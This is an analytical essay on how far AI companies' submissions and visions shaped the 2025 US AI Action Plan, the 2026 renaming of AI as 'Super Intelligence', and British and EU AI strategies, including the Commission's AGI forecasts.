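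Civil society groups wanted bias audits, ways for people to challenge automated decisions, and freedom for states to experiment with their own laws. They shared industry's interest in education and training, but Carvão and colleagues describe the overall agreement between the two sides as limited and mostly rhetorical.

That contrast is clearer in the 45 comments than in the full set, where "civil society" includes private individuals, state governments, JPMorgan Chase and every trade association. This puts the US Chamber of Commerce in the same category as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Gemini also had instructions to label any comment about American leadership in a global race as that of a national security hawk. The government had asked how to sustain American dominance, so some commenters may have received this label just for answering the question.

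The filter is a bigger problem for anyone interested in counter-visions. The researchers cite, as an example, a discarded comment that called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. They removed it because it offered nothing constructive, but rejecting AI is also a view about policy. They did keep 463 comments that fitted only one worldview, most of which strongly opposed the current direction of AI, often because companies train models on creative work without permission.

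Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP compared comments from 755 organisations with the finished plan. They found that the White House had granted popular requests for AI training, energy and datacentres, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan left out guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which many organisations had also wanted. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented also raised copyright. By contrast, only a few organisations made "woke AI" a priority. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan don't report how many organisations made each request, so it is hard to tell how widely each was supported.

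The two studies give different impressions of where the plan's pressure on state AI laws came from. The IAPP lists it among the administration's own ideas, while Carvão and colleagues found that overriding state laws was one of industry's main demands. The difference probably comes from their samples. Sixteen large technology companies would make up only about 2% of the IAPP's 755 organisations, so a search for general trends could easily miss their demands. Reading the submissions of a few powerful companies is a better way to find out what they got.

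### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for

Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals on 6 March. OpenAI (2025) and Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), followed a week later. The table compares their main requests with the plan. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model, and the H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

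| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI race with China | Adopted: American AI should prevail over China's | Adopted: widen the lead over China | Adopted: protect the American lead in a global competition | The goal is "global dominance" |
| Energy and datacentres | Partly adopted: faster permits, more power lines, federal financing | Partly adopted: faster permits, federal land, 50 more gigawatts by 2027 | Adopted: faster permits and a better grid | Faster permits, federal land and grid upgrades, but no gigawatt target |
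| Federal override of state law | Partly adopted: override state laws on the security of advanced models | No request | Partly adopted: override state laws on advanced models | Possible loss of federal funds for states with burdensome AI rules, but no override |
| Copyright | Absent: protect training on copyrighted work | No request | Absent: protect training on copyrighted work | No mention |
| Export controls | Partly adopted: sell to more countries and keep China out | Partly adopted: stricter chip controls. Rejected: block H20 sales to China | Partly adopted: "balanced" controls that help American sales | More exports to allies and tighter enforcement |
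| Government adoption | Partly adopted: quicker approval and purchasing, custom security models | Adopted: AI tools for staff across government | Partly adopted: simpler purchasing and compatible systems from several suppliers | Access for staff who could benefit, and a shared system for choosing models |
| Open models | Adopted: support both open and closed models | Absent: limit exports of some model weights | No request | Support for open models, with developers free to choose |
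| Safety testing | Partly adopted: voluntary tests in return for legal protections | Partly adopted: government tests, and required tests if evidence shows critical risks | Adopted: voluntary tests and technical standards | Government tests in partnership with developers, but no legal duty |

Of these 22 requests, the White House adopted seven, partly adopted 11, left out three and rejected one. These counts may overstate the companies' influence, because three of the seven adopted requests are about winning the AI race, which was already government policy in January, and broad requests such as "faster permits" are easy to satisfy.

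Whether the plan "partly adopted" OpenAI's proposal on state law depends on what that phrase covers. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed in 2025, and it wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership to be exempt from some state rules. It acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not have granted the exemption in an advisory plan. Under the plan, agencies that award discretionary funding should instead consider a state's AI rules and limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. They should also not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

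OpenAI had warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The plan does not address copyright, but according to the IAPP, Trump said in his speech announcing it that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. The omission probably hurt the individual commenters more than the companies, which could continue training their models unless a court stopped them.

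### Where the companies disagreed

The companies disagreed most sharply about exports. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle tier could buy. Anthropic wanted to tighten a provision that let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. It thought this made smuggling too easy. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier and remove their limits. Google complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies.

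The White House combined stricter enforcement of export controls with a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, so each company could find something to like. But shortly before the plan came out, the administration had reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Anthropic objected in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that these sales would help make up for China's shortage of AI chips.

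Open models, which anyone can download and modify, also divided the industry. Meta opposed export controls on them and, in its submission, called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" (quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*). Anthropic wanted export limits on certain model weights, also to stay ahead of China. The White House's position was closer to Meta's. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described its support for open models as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American openness.

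Meta and Anthropic used the AI race with China to argue for opposite policies, so a government's belief in that race is little evidence of which company it has been listening to.

On safety, OpenAI proposed voluntary testing in return for protection from some liability and state rules. Anthropic wanted the government to first develop the ability to gather evidence of critical national security risks, then require developers to test their models if it found such evidence. Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", but its position seems to have shifted somewhat. Its later paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* says that recent advances in areas such as cybersecurity and biology have shown the need for appropriate safeguards on the most advanced models.

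### A race that America could lose

Three of Trump's advisers signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios on science and technology, David Sacks on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio on national security. They compared AI to the space race and called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose".

The 2025 US AI Action Plan takes AI's arrival for granted, though it does not explicitly call it inevitable. It promises that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and treats only the winner of the race as uncertain. This is still a version of the inevitability frame, because a country in a race has no obvious way to decline to take part.

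The plan most strongly repeats the companies' claim about rivals, one of their four claims about inevitability. It also includes the claim that AI will take the form of large models in datacentres, since one of its three parts is about building datacentres, chip factories and power supplies. The advisers summarise this part as "Build, Baby, Build!" But the plan also covers drones, self-driving cars and robots, and it allows that future breakthroughs could change the field as much as large language models did.

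The plan mostly leaves out the companies' predictions about when advanced AI will arrive. Anthropic had told the government that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", perhaps as soon as late 2026, and had repeated Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a datacentre. OpenAI had written that the American industry was approaching AGI. The plan's introduction and recommendations give no date for such AI and do not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The closest they come is a warning that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future". The White House may have doubted the forecasts, or may not have needed them to justify policies it already wanted.

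The plan also describes slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to AI's benefits. It attributes this partly to distrust and lack of understanding in fields such as healthcare, and recommends a campaign for a "try-first" culture, which would be unnecessary if AI were certain to spread by itself.

### Gains for workers and the nation

The people the plan aims to empower are mainly workers. The advisers promised well-paid jobs building AI infrastructure and a higher standard of living for all Americans, and described AI as complementing people's work, "not replacing it". However, the plan also recommends retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and setting up a research hub to study AI's effects on the labour market, so the government evidently allowed for the possibility that AI would replace some workers.

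OpenAI's vision focused more on individuals. The company called for "freedom of intelligence", which it defined as the freedom to access and benefit from AGI without interference from autocrats or "layers of laws and bureaucracy". It cited ChatGPT's more than 400 million users as evidence of what people were already doing with AI. The plan contains no equivalent promise that everyone will have a personal assistant, and it does not use the number of users as a measure of public benefit.

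The Action Plan comes closest to the companies' claims about personal assistants and access in its recommendations for the federal workforce. There, the users would be civil servants and soldiers, and their employer would choose the tools. Anthropic had proposed identifying every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and adding suitable AI systems to that work, which it wrote "would effectively provide every government worker with an AI-powered assistant". The plan recommends that agencies, as far as practicable, give all employees whose work could benefit access to advanced language models and train them to use the tools. It also recommends that the Department of Defense list priority tasks to automate.

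### How much came from the companies?

The plan and the 2025 submissions are both enthusiastic about a race and about less regulation. This is very weak evidence that the submissions influenced the plan, because Trump's first administration had already promised to remove barriers to innovation, and Kratsios worked in that White House too.

Some of the language clearly went from the government to the companies. OpenAI opened its submission with the policy statement from Trump's January order and a quotation from Vice President Vance. Google also quoted Vance and looked forward to an "AI-powered golden era of opportunity", which sounds much like the "golden age" in Trump's speeches. Officials wrote that the opportunity was "ours to seize", a stock expression that they need not have borrowed from Google, whose summary of its proposals contains similar wording.

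Matches in specific details are better evidence of borrowing than general agreement. OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan recommends checking adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority, and the plan directs them to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier projects. True Ventures proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies could exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and the plan includes a centre with exactly that name.

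Even these matches could have other explanations. Backdoors and foreign influence are routine concerns for security officials, and other industries already had information-sharing centres, so extending the idea to AI was an obvious step. Someone searching 10,068 comments could also find a match for almost any recommendation. Early drafts of the plan would help to show whether these recommendations came from the companies.

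Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. That seems fair for energy permits and the use of AI in government, but its list of similarities slightly overstates the overlap. The list says the plan tasks the Office of Management and Budget with addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles". That wording comes from Anthropic's submission and does not appear in the plan's recommendations. Anthropic also lists the plan's search for regulations that impede AI, but its submission had asked about barriers within federal agencies, while the plan covers the whole economy.

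OpenAI and Google both stated in their submissions that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so there is little reason to expect the plan to credit them. Business groups praised the plan in statements that the White House collected and The American Presidency Project archived, but their praise shows only that the plan suited them.

Personal contacts may have mattered more than the consultation. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. The podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that links Washington with Silicon Valley, hosted the event at which Trump was to appear on the day of the plan's release (Good Morning America, 2025). *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, links the advisers Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan to the plan. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an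 investment firm that lobbied against state AI laws. In April 2025 Ball co-wrote a commentary arguing that such laws threaten innovation. People with these backgrounds would have seen state rules as a problem even without a letter from OpenAI.

### Money and legal force

The plan's recommendations, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contain no dollar figures. They give a lot of work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which handles testing and standards, but the IAPP notes that its budget and staff had been cut. The IAPP also doubts whether other agencies losing staff or funding could carry out their parts.

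The three July orders immediately gave some of the recommendations legal force. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the "woke AI" order implements the recommendation that agencies buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias". That recommendation came mainly from the administration and imposes a condition on the companies. The orders on datacentres and exports are much closer to what the companies had asked for.

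The plan's first recommendation was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP asked them that autumn, which gave the companies another chance to say what they wanted. In a filing dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan and called electricity "a strategic asset". The datacentre votes of November 2026 showed that faster federal permits can't guarantee local consent.

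Shortly before the plan appeared, Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some of these laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" rules could also lose part of their broadband funding. This made the plan's threat more concrete, but an executive order can't override state laws as a federal statute could, and parts of the industry were still campaigning for a statute in the 2026 midterms.

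The government adopted AI quickly, helped by the companies offering it to federal agencies for almost nothing in August 2025. Anthropic's request for AI throughout government was among its closest matches with the plan, but its later conflict with the Pentagon showed that this had not secured its position as a supplier.

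## Why did the US government rename AI "Super Intelligence"?

On 29 September 2026, the White House told the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The 2025 AI Action Plan, which it had published fourteen months earlier, does not use the word "superintelligence". AI companies had been promising superintelligence for years, but the sequence of events makes it much less clear than it first seems that the government borrowed the term from them.

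### How the word reached the White House

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name, much of which is about how people might lose control of such a machine.

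Companies kept Bostrom's meaning but made superintelligence a goal. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led that team, left OpenAI the next year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, shortly before Zuckerberg published his essay on the subject.

President Trump objected to the word "artificial". In September 2026, amid protests over datacentres and concern about jobs, he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, for a better name. He posted several polls, and "superior intelligence" won at least one, according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made AI "sound fake and it is not fake", and that all US documents would now use "super". In the same speech he compared warnings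 about AI to what he called the climate "hoax".

Trump then put "super" and "superior" to another vote. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He signed the order a week after the speech.

### What the order changes

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies to non-statutory documents, including official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Stanciuc, it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. Laws that mention artificial intelligence keep that wording until Congress amends them.

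The order renaming AI, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), says today's best systems are far beyond what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. It says they help "amplify human ingenuity" and are "empowering Americans to achieve what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and other fields. For these reasons, it says, they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

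This is close to the companies' empowerment frame, and closer than most of the Action Plan. But the order does not promise anyone a personal assistant or measure success by the number of users. It also gives no date for the arrival of AI that surpasses people, because it describes the new era as already begun.

The order gives Super Intelligence the same legal definition that artificial intelligence already had in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Congress enacted that definition in January 2021 (GovInfo), and Trump's January 2025 order commissioning the Action Plan also used it (Federal Register, 2025).

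Under this definition, an email spam filter probably counts as Super Intelligence. In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The term fits the strongest models of 2026 better than it would have fit those of 2021, but the order also applies it to the weakest systems.

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the 2021 definition and mentions no other. Kratsios may have missed the deadline, or he may have delivered a draft that the White House has not published.

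### Who followed whom?

Trump seems to have wanted a more impressive adjective than "artificial", which he said sounded fake. He did not say that AI had surpassed human minds or soon would. He was also willing to use "superior", which is not the companies' term. This suggests that he was not simply borrowing their word, although they used it first and their leaders had plenty of contact with the administration. Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke the existing concept, and the White House did not immediately answer when asked.

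The order's definition is further evidence that officials did not borrow the term from the companies. It omits the one thing Bostrom and the companies agree on, that superintelligence is far more capable than people. Officials may still have taken the word from the companies without its meaning.

A second explanation, that the companies deferred to the president, fits what happened after the order much better. On 4 October a user on X asked Elon Musk whether he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his company SpaceX, as SpaceXSI. He replied, "Yes, we will make that change", but gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The unit had adopted the name SpaceXAI only in July.

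On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The next day Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced that its AIForce platform was now called SIForce. *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026) points out that the order covers only federal agencies, so private companies did not have to change anything. OpenAI and several other companies with "AI" in their names declined to comment.

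Speaking off the record to Axios, some company representatives said their companies generally supported the new name and would use it with the president and the federal government, while others did not expect it to catch on elsewhere. One source compared it to the "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives adopted. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) also describes how Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said "AI" at the White House, corrected himself and said, "I am going to get good at this."

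Deference can't explain everything, though. Zuckerberg had used "superintelligence" as a brand long before the order, and Huang went further than it required when he began to call datacentres "super intelligence factories".

Huang's phrase supports a third explanation, Lawler's own, that the government and the companies both wanted to escape AI's unpopularity. Communities were organising against datacentres, younger workers were worried about their careers, and people inside the industry were warning of catastrophe. Trump's advisers had told him that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. After a White House lunch with technology executives on 29 September, he predicted that datacentres were "going to be very popular".

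This seems the best explanation of the timing, but the evidence is circumstantial. Trump did not say he was trying to make AI more popular, and "superintelligence" is an odd choice for that purpose, since researchers use it when they warn about human extinction. The new name was not immediately popular either. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

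The three explanations are compatible. The companies had made the word familiar, the backlash gave Trump a reason to want a new name, and some companies then copied his version. Only the first step could count as a company's vision reaching the government, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

### What came with the new name

At the White House on the same day, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The one-page text asks each company to maintain four layers of oversight: its own controls, a safety team drawn from its staff, checks by independent auditors or evaluators, and a board committee that tracks whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal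 requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026).

The accord suited Trump, who did not want new safety rules. He told reporters that the executives believed in "tremendous self-regulation", and that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation anyway. But Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks, according to a chief executive cited in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months after signing, Amodei proposed his legal waiting period for more capable models.

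On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has 120 days to do its work, which would end around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

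Its members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent has encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Emil Michael of the Pentagon is wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office and co-chairs the Force, told Curi that regulating on the basis of "a static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences. That is a fair objection to a law that lists particular tests, since the list would soon be out of date, but a weaker one to a law that only requires an independent audit.

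Kupor and other officials also argue that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. They seem to mean that a company could be liable if it reassured investors after an auditor had warned its board of a dangerous flaw. But securities law mainly protects investors, so a company might not violate it by releasing the model after honestly disclosing the flaw.

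The table separates the duties that bind someone from the promises that do not.

| Measure | Who it applies to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming order | Federal executive agencies | Binding, with exemptions for statutes and existing rules, contracts and grants |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | Voluntary |
| Commerce Department reviews of new models | Companies that agree to take part | Voluntary |
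| Super Intelligence Force | Officials who will advise the president | No statutory authority |
| California's order on terminology | California's state agencies | Binding |

Both binding orders in this table are about vocabulary. On 29 September, the president told civil servants which words to use and accepted a promise from the companies about how they would control their models. The accord had no legal force, but the White House was considering whether to give it some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

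The Commerce Department's reviews may matter more than the accord, because in them the government assesses particular models. Curi reports that the department has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The renaming did not cause these reviews, which began before it.

### Resistance and uneven use

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected almost immediately, ordering state agencies on 30 September to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government preferred. In early December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said he could guarantee that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general from the following year. He would still accept the term for a large language model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it, so he was defending the word's older meaning.

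Federal officials have mostly complied, but not consistently. On the day of Trump's "ENEMY" post, the White House was still using "AI", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which cites Axios. Giella found both terms on agency websites two months later. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

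Some of this inconsistency is probably normal for a renaming. The Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization project, or MAESTRO, can't easily replace "AI" without spoiling its acronym. But the inconsistency also suggests that officials treat the two terms as interchangeable, which the order's definition encourages.

### Does a new word count as embedding?

The renaming order counts as embedding in a narrow sense, because it is a rule and rules are one sign of embedding. But it is hard to find anything the government now does differently because of the word. The legal definition is the same, existing contracts and grants continue as before, and the companies could have signed an identical accord on "artificial intelligence". The Force carries the new name, but it is temporary and can only advise.

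The name change therefore has not, so far, embedded a corporate vision of AI in national strategy. That would require something like a statute that adopted the term and attached funding or duties to it. Lieu's comments suggest that Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, and the next president could easily revoke the order.

The name may still have some effect, because it makes superintelligence in the older sense, meaning systems that surpass people, harder to discuss. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, uses the older sense when he warns that people could not control superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Senator Bernie Sanders also uses it when he calls for a ban on superintelligence. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, but the word alone no longer shows whether an American official means all AI or only systems that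 surpass people.

The renaming causes a similar problem for researchers who compare strategies. Before September 2026, the word "superintelligence" in a US government document would have been fairly good evidence that its author had been reading work by AI companies or the researchers who inspired them. Since then, the author may only have been following instructions.

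## Do British and EU strategies repeat the companies' vision?

Britain and the European Union published their main AI strategies in 2025. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 13 January, a week before Trump returned to office, and the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) on 9 April. Both came before the US Action Plan in July. The Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), which is about getting businesses and public bodies to use AI, followed in October.

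### Who wrote the British plan

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and investor, wrote the British plan. He chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned the plan from him in July 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford also co-founded and chaired the investor Entrepreneur First, as Whittaker notes in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*. The government later made him the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, according to Mondaq's *Decoding the UK's AI ambitions*.

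Clifford does not list the people he consulted, but his 19 footnotes give some idea. Two cite only "Business leader interviews, August 2024" for his claims that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI can cut the time needed to produce structured documents by 20 to 80%. Readers can't check either figure. His estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, by the research firm Public First (not the American political group of the same name). Other footnotes cite a manifesto from the Startup Coalition, the Tony Blair Institute, Stanford's AI Index and the French government. None of the 19 cites OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

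So business supplied some of the numbers, but the footnotes don't show that a frontier AI company supplied the plan's vision. Many of the recommendations seem closer to the interests of start-ups and their investors. Clifford wants easier visas for skilled workers, small government contracts that start-ups can win quickly, and payment for start-ups that get through each round of a tender. He also wants British copyright rules on text and data mining, the automated copying that developers use to collect training material, to be at least as competitive as the EU's. Large companies would like that too, and OpenAI and Google asked the US government for similar protection two months later.

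He goes furthest on regulation. He proposes that every regulator report each year on how it has enabled innovation. If that did not work, he thinks ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could issue licences for trials of AI products that would override existing regulators' rules, and it would accept liability for the risks. But he also wants more money for the AI Safety Institute, as the government's testing body was then called, and a quick decision on how to regulate frontier models.

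### A bet on continued progress

Clifford does not present advanced AI as certain to arrive. He accepts that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, and adds, "My judgement is that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue." He does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence.

His main argument is that investing in AI is an "asymmetric bet", because investing too little is much riskier than investing too much. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from today's AI and from the infrastructure and skilled people it has paid for. If progress continues and Britain has not invested, other countries will decide the future of science, technology and work.

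This is a better argument than inevitability, because someone who doubts the forecasts can still accept it. But he doesn't quantify what Britain would lose by investing too much, such as public money that could have gone to hospitals or electricity that could have gone to factories. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how lopsided the bet is. Even if Britain invests heavily, companies in California could still make the important decisions.

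He hedges less as the plan goes on. In the third part he writes that agents will arrive "very soon" and that AI will be a dominant factor in the economy and national security by 2029 if the trend of the previous five years holds. His figures for that trend are not quite consistent. He writes that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, which is about 6.3 times more each year, but in a footnote he assumes that computing needs will keep growing fourfold each year, or about 1,000 times over five years.

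His target for public computing looks modest even at the lower rate. He wants the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030 so that Britain can "run to stand still". If computing needs quadruple every year, they will grow twentyfold in a little over two years. The expanded resource could still help universities and start-ups train useful models, but it would fall well behind the leading companies.

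Clifford is much less tentative about competition. He wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier, and he doubts that the market alone will produce a challenger to the companies already there. He cites Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as examples of how to do it, whereas the Trump administration talks of free markets. Yet he also wants Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", most of them American companies. The government signed its memorandum with Anthropic a month later.

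### What the government accepted

Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, endorsed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in his foreword to the UK government's response, writing that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". The government accepted 48 of the plan's 50 recommendations and partly accepted the other two, according to Whittaker.

The firmest commitments were on computing. As SCL reported in *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers promised the twentyfold expansion, a new supercomputer that would double the Research Resource's capacity, and an extension for Archer2, a scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. Clifford expects each pound to buy eight times as much computing by 2030. If he is right, twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much as today's.

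A year later, UK ministers said in a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, that they had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. This is weaker evidence of embedding than it looks, because the government assessed its own progress and the count gives a twentyfold expansion of public computing the same weight as the appointment of "AI Sector Champions". The government's publication page listed no changes to the text of the original plan by then.

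### AGI as a reason for gigafactories

The European Commission, which proposes and carries out EU policy, went further than Clifford in its predictions about AI. In the AI Continent Action Plan, it writes that the next generation of models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", which would match human capabilities. In a document from October, it uses a more demanding definition of AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task that humans can. The Commission footnotes many small details in both documents but gives no source for either passage about AGI.

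The April passage is part of the case for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. The EU's largest AI supercomputers have up to 25,000. The Commission argues that leading the next wave of models will take far more computing power, and it hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five of these centres. Governments before 2021 mostly wrote about factories, cars and hospitals, whereas this strategy includes the companies' claim about the form AI will take, along with a spending plan.

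*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the AGI passage shows the Commission turning the speculation of American chief executives into policy. The paper may be right about where the idea started, but by April 2025 AGI was a common subject in the news, so officials could have picked it up without listening to any particular company. The Commission also wanted gigafactories for other reasons, including scientific collaboration and less dependence on foreign technology, so it would probably have proposed large computing centres without the idea of AGI, though perhaps not such large ones.

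The Commission's language about rivals is more hopeful than the American version. "The global race for leadership in AI is far from over," it writes, which implies that Europe is behind but can catch up. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, reconstructed the narratives in American, Chinese and EU government documents. They found that the EU comes across as more of a bystander to the contest between the other two, and that its own ambition is to lead on international norms and standards. This is compatible with the Commission's talk of a race, which it can use to win support for investment without expecting Europe to dominate.

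### Where von der Leyen got her forecast

Six weeks after the AI Continent Action Plan, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a more specific prediction. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She did not give a source for either date.

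The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked for one under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission took about three months to reply. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

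Officials rarely name company leaders as their source for a claim about AI's future. The ICCL's open letter of 10 November 2025 confirms the names of the three executives but leaves out Bengio. That omission makes the Commission look more dependent on the companies than its own reply suggests.

The letter began with 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and had more than 200 a week later. The signatories called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the extract in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They asked von der Leyen to retract her statement, examine companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial evidence.

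A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year and meant only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That reading is generous because von der Leyen had said "already next year", although she claimed only that AI would "approach" human reasoning.

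Her forecast has held up better than the letter. In April 2026, experts gathered by the Commission's AI Office said that frontier AI, which had performed poorly on even simple tasks about three years earlier, was nearly too capable for the available tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The scientists' complaint about method is stronger. Three of the four named people run companies that profit from high expectations of AI, and the Commission regulates such companies, so it should have checked their forecasts independently, even if they later proved right.

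Another reason for caution about the four names is that the Commission may have found them with a chatbot. On 14 November the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Commission had used generative AI in its public documents without saying so. The complaint concerned the same reply, and L'Indipendente reports that the evidence included a link to an address associated with ChatGPT. If an official asked a chatbot to find support for the forecast, the Commission may have added the four names afterwards as a justification, and the speechwriter may have got the idea somewhere else.

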